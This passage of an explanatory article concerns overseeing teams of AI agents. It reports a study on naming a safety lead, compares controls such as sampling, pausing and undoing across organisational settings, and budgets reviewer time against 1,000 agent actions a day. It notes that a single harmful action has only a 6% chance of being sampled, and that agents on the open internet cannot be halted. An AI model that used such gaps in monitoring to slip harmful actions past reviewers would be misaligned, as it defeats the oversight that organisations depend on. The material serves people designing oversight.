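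Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the teams' average score by 26 points. Having the manager write down the safety requirements raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32. Telling every agent it was responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work.

The same two measures worked best when the agents built a news recommender that was meant to avoid misinformation, although the evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker there. In both tasks, raising the safety score lowered performance on the business goal. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the safety lead was an agent rather than a person. Their results therefore directly support naming a lead within a team of agents, but are only suggestive about human reviewers. Still, naming one person per shift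 who can halt the agents takes very little effort.

### Who can apply these controls?

A company can use all of these methods on its own agents but has much less power over other people's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, distinguishes agents within one organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet.

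| Control | Within one organisation | Between organisations with common rules | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Can cover every action | Needs shared records | Covers only what reaches the organisation |
| Pausing | Can stop every agent | A shared platform can pause everyone | Can stop only its own agents |
| Undoing | Restores a saved version | Needs a cooling-off period or the other side's consent | Often impossible |
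| Tracing origin | Uses its own accounts | Needs a shared identity system | No authority issues identities |

Organisations that deal with each other have to put most of these controls in their contract before anything goes wrong. A buyer whose agent has placed a mistaken order can't insist on a cooling-off period afterwards, when the seller may already have shipped the goods.

On the open internet, even sampling by origin may fail. The framework cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found that about 17,000 people owned more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A reviewer who treated those agents as independent sources would badly overestimate how much a sample showed.

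Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can halt agents across the internet. It is also unclear whether a company that triggered such a halt would have legal protection. An organisation that receives work from strangers' agents therefore has to rely mainly on limiting what it accepts and what that work can do before someone reviews it.

### Thirty hours and 1,000 actions

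Suppose a company has five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on review, and its agents take 1,000 actions a day in the course of 40 tasks. If the share of irreversible actions matches Anthropic's figure, there will be eight a day. Suppose another 30 change live systems in ways that the company can undo for two days. The team could divide its time like this:

| Work | Items per day | Minutes each | Total time |
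|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and permissions | 40 | 10 | 6 h 40 min |
| Irreversible actions, before they happen | 8 | 30 | 4 h |
| Changes to live systems, within two days | 30 | 10 | 5 h |
| Random sample of the other 962 actions | 60 | 6 | 6 h |
| Planted errors | 10 | 6 | 1 h |
| Reserve | | | 7 h 20 min |
| Total | | | 30 h |

Reviewers would read 98 of the 1,000 actions. Over five working days the random sample reaches 300, which gives the team about a 95% chance of catching at least one fault if 1% of ordinary actions are faulty and reviewers recognise the faults. If just one of the 962 actions is harmful, the team has a 6% chance of sampling it. The company has to rely on automatic checks, narrow permissions and the ability to undo actions to limit the damage from that one.

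The reserve is about a quarter of the team's time. Without it, the queue would grow quickly whenever several urgent items arrived together. Reviewers also need it to trace faults found in the sample. On quiet days they could do some of the agents' tasks by hand to keep up their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, so nobody should spend six hours on the same row of the table.

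The minutes are guesses, and a real team would replace them with its own measurements. It could also shift time between rows. If reviewers found no faults in the sample for several weeks and were catching most of the planted errors, the team might sample less and spend longer on plans.

If the agents' work grew in proportion, the team would use up its reserve at about 1,470 actions a day. The sample and the planted errors would still take seven hours, but the other reviews would fill the remaining 23 hours. At 10,000 actions a day, reviewing the irreversible ones alone would take 40 hours. Long before that, the person in charge would have to pause some agents, hire more reviewers or redesign the work so that fewer actions were irreversible.
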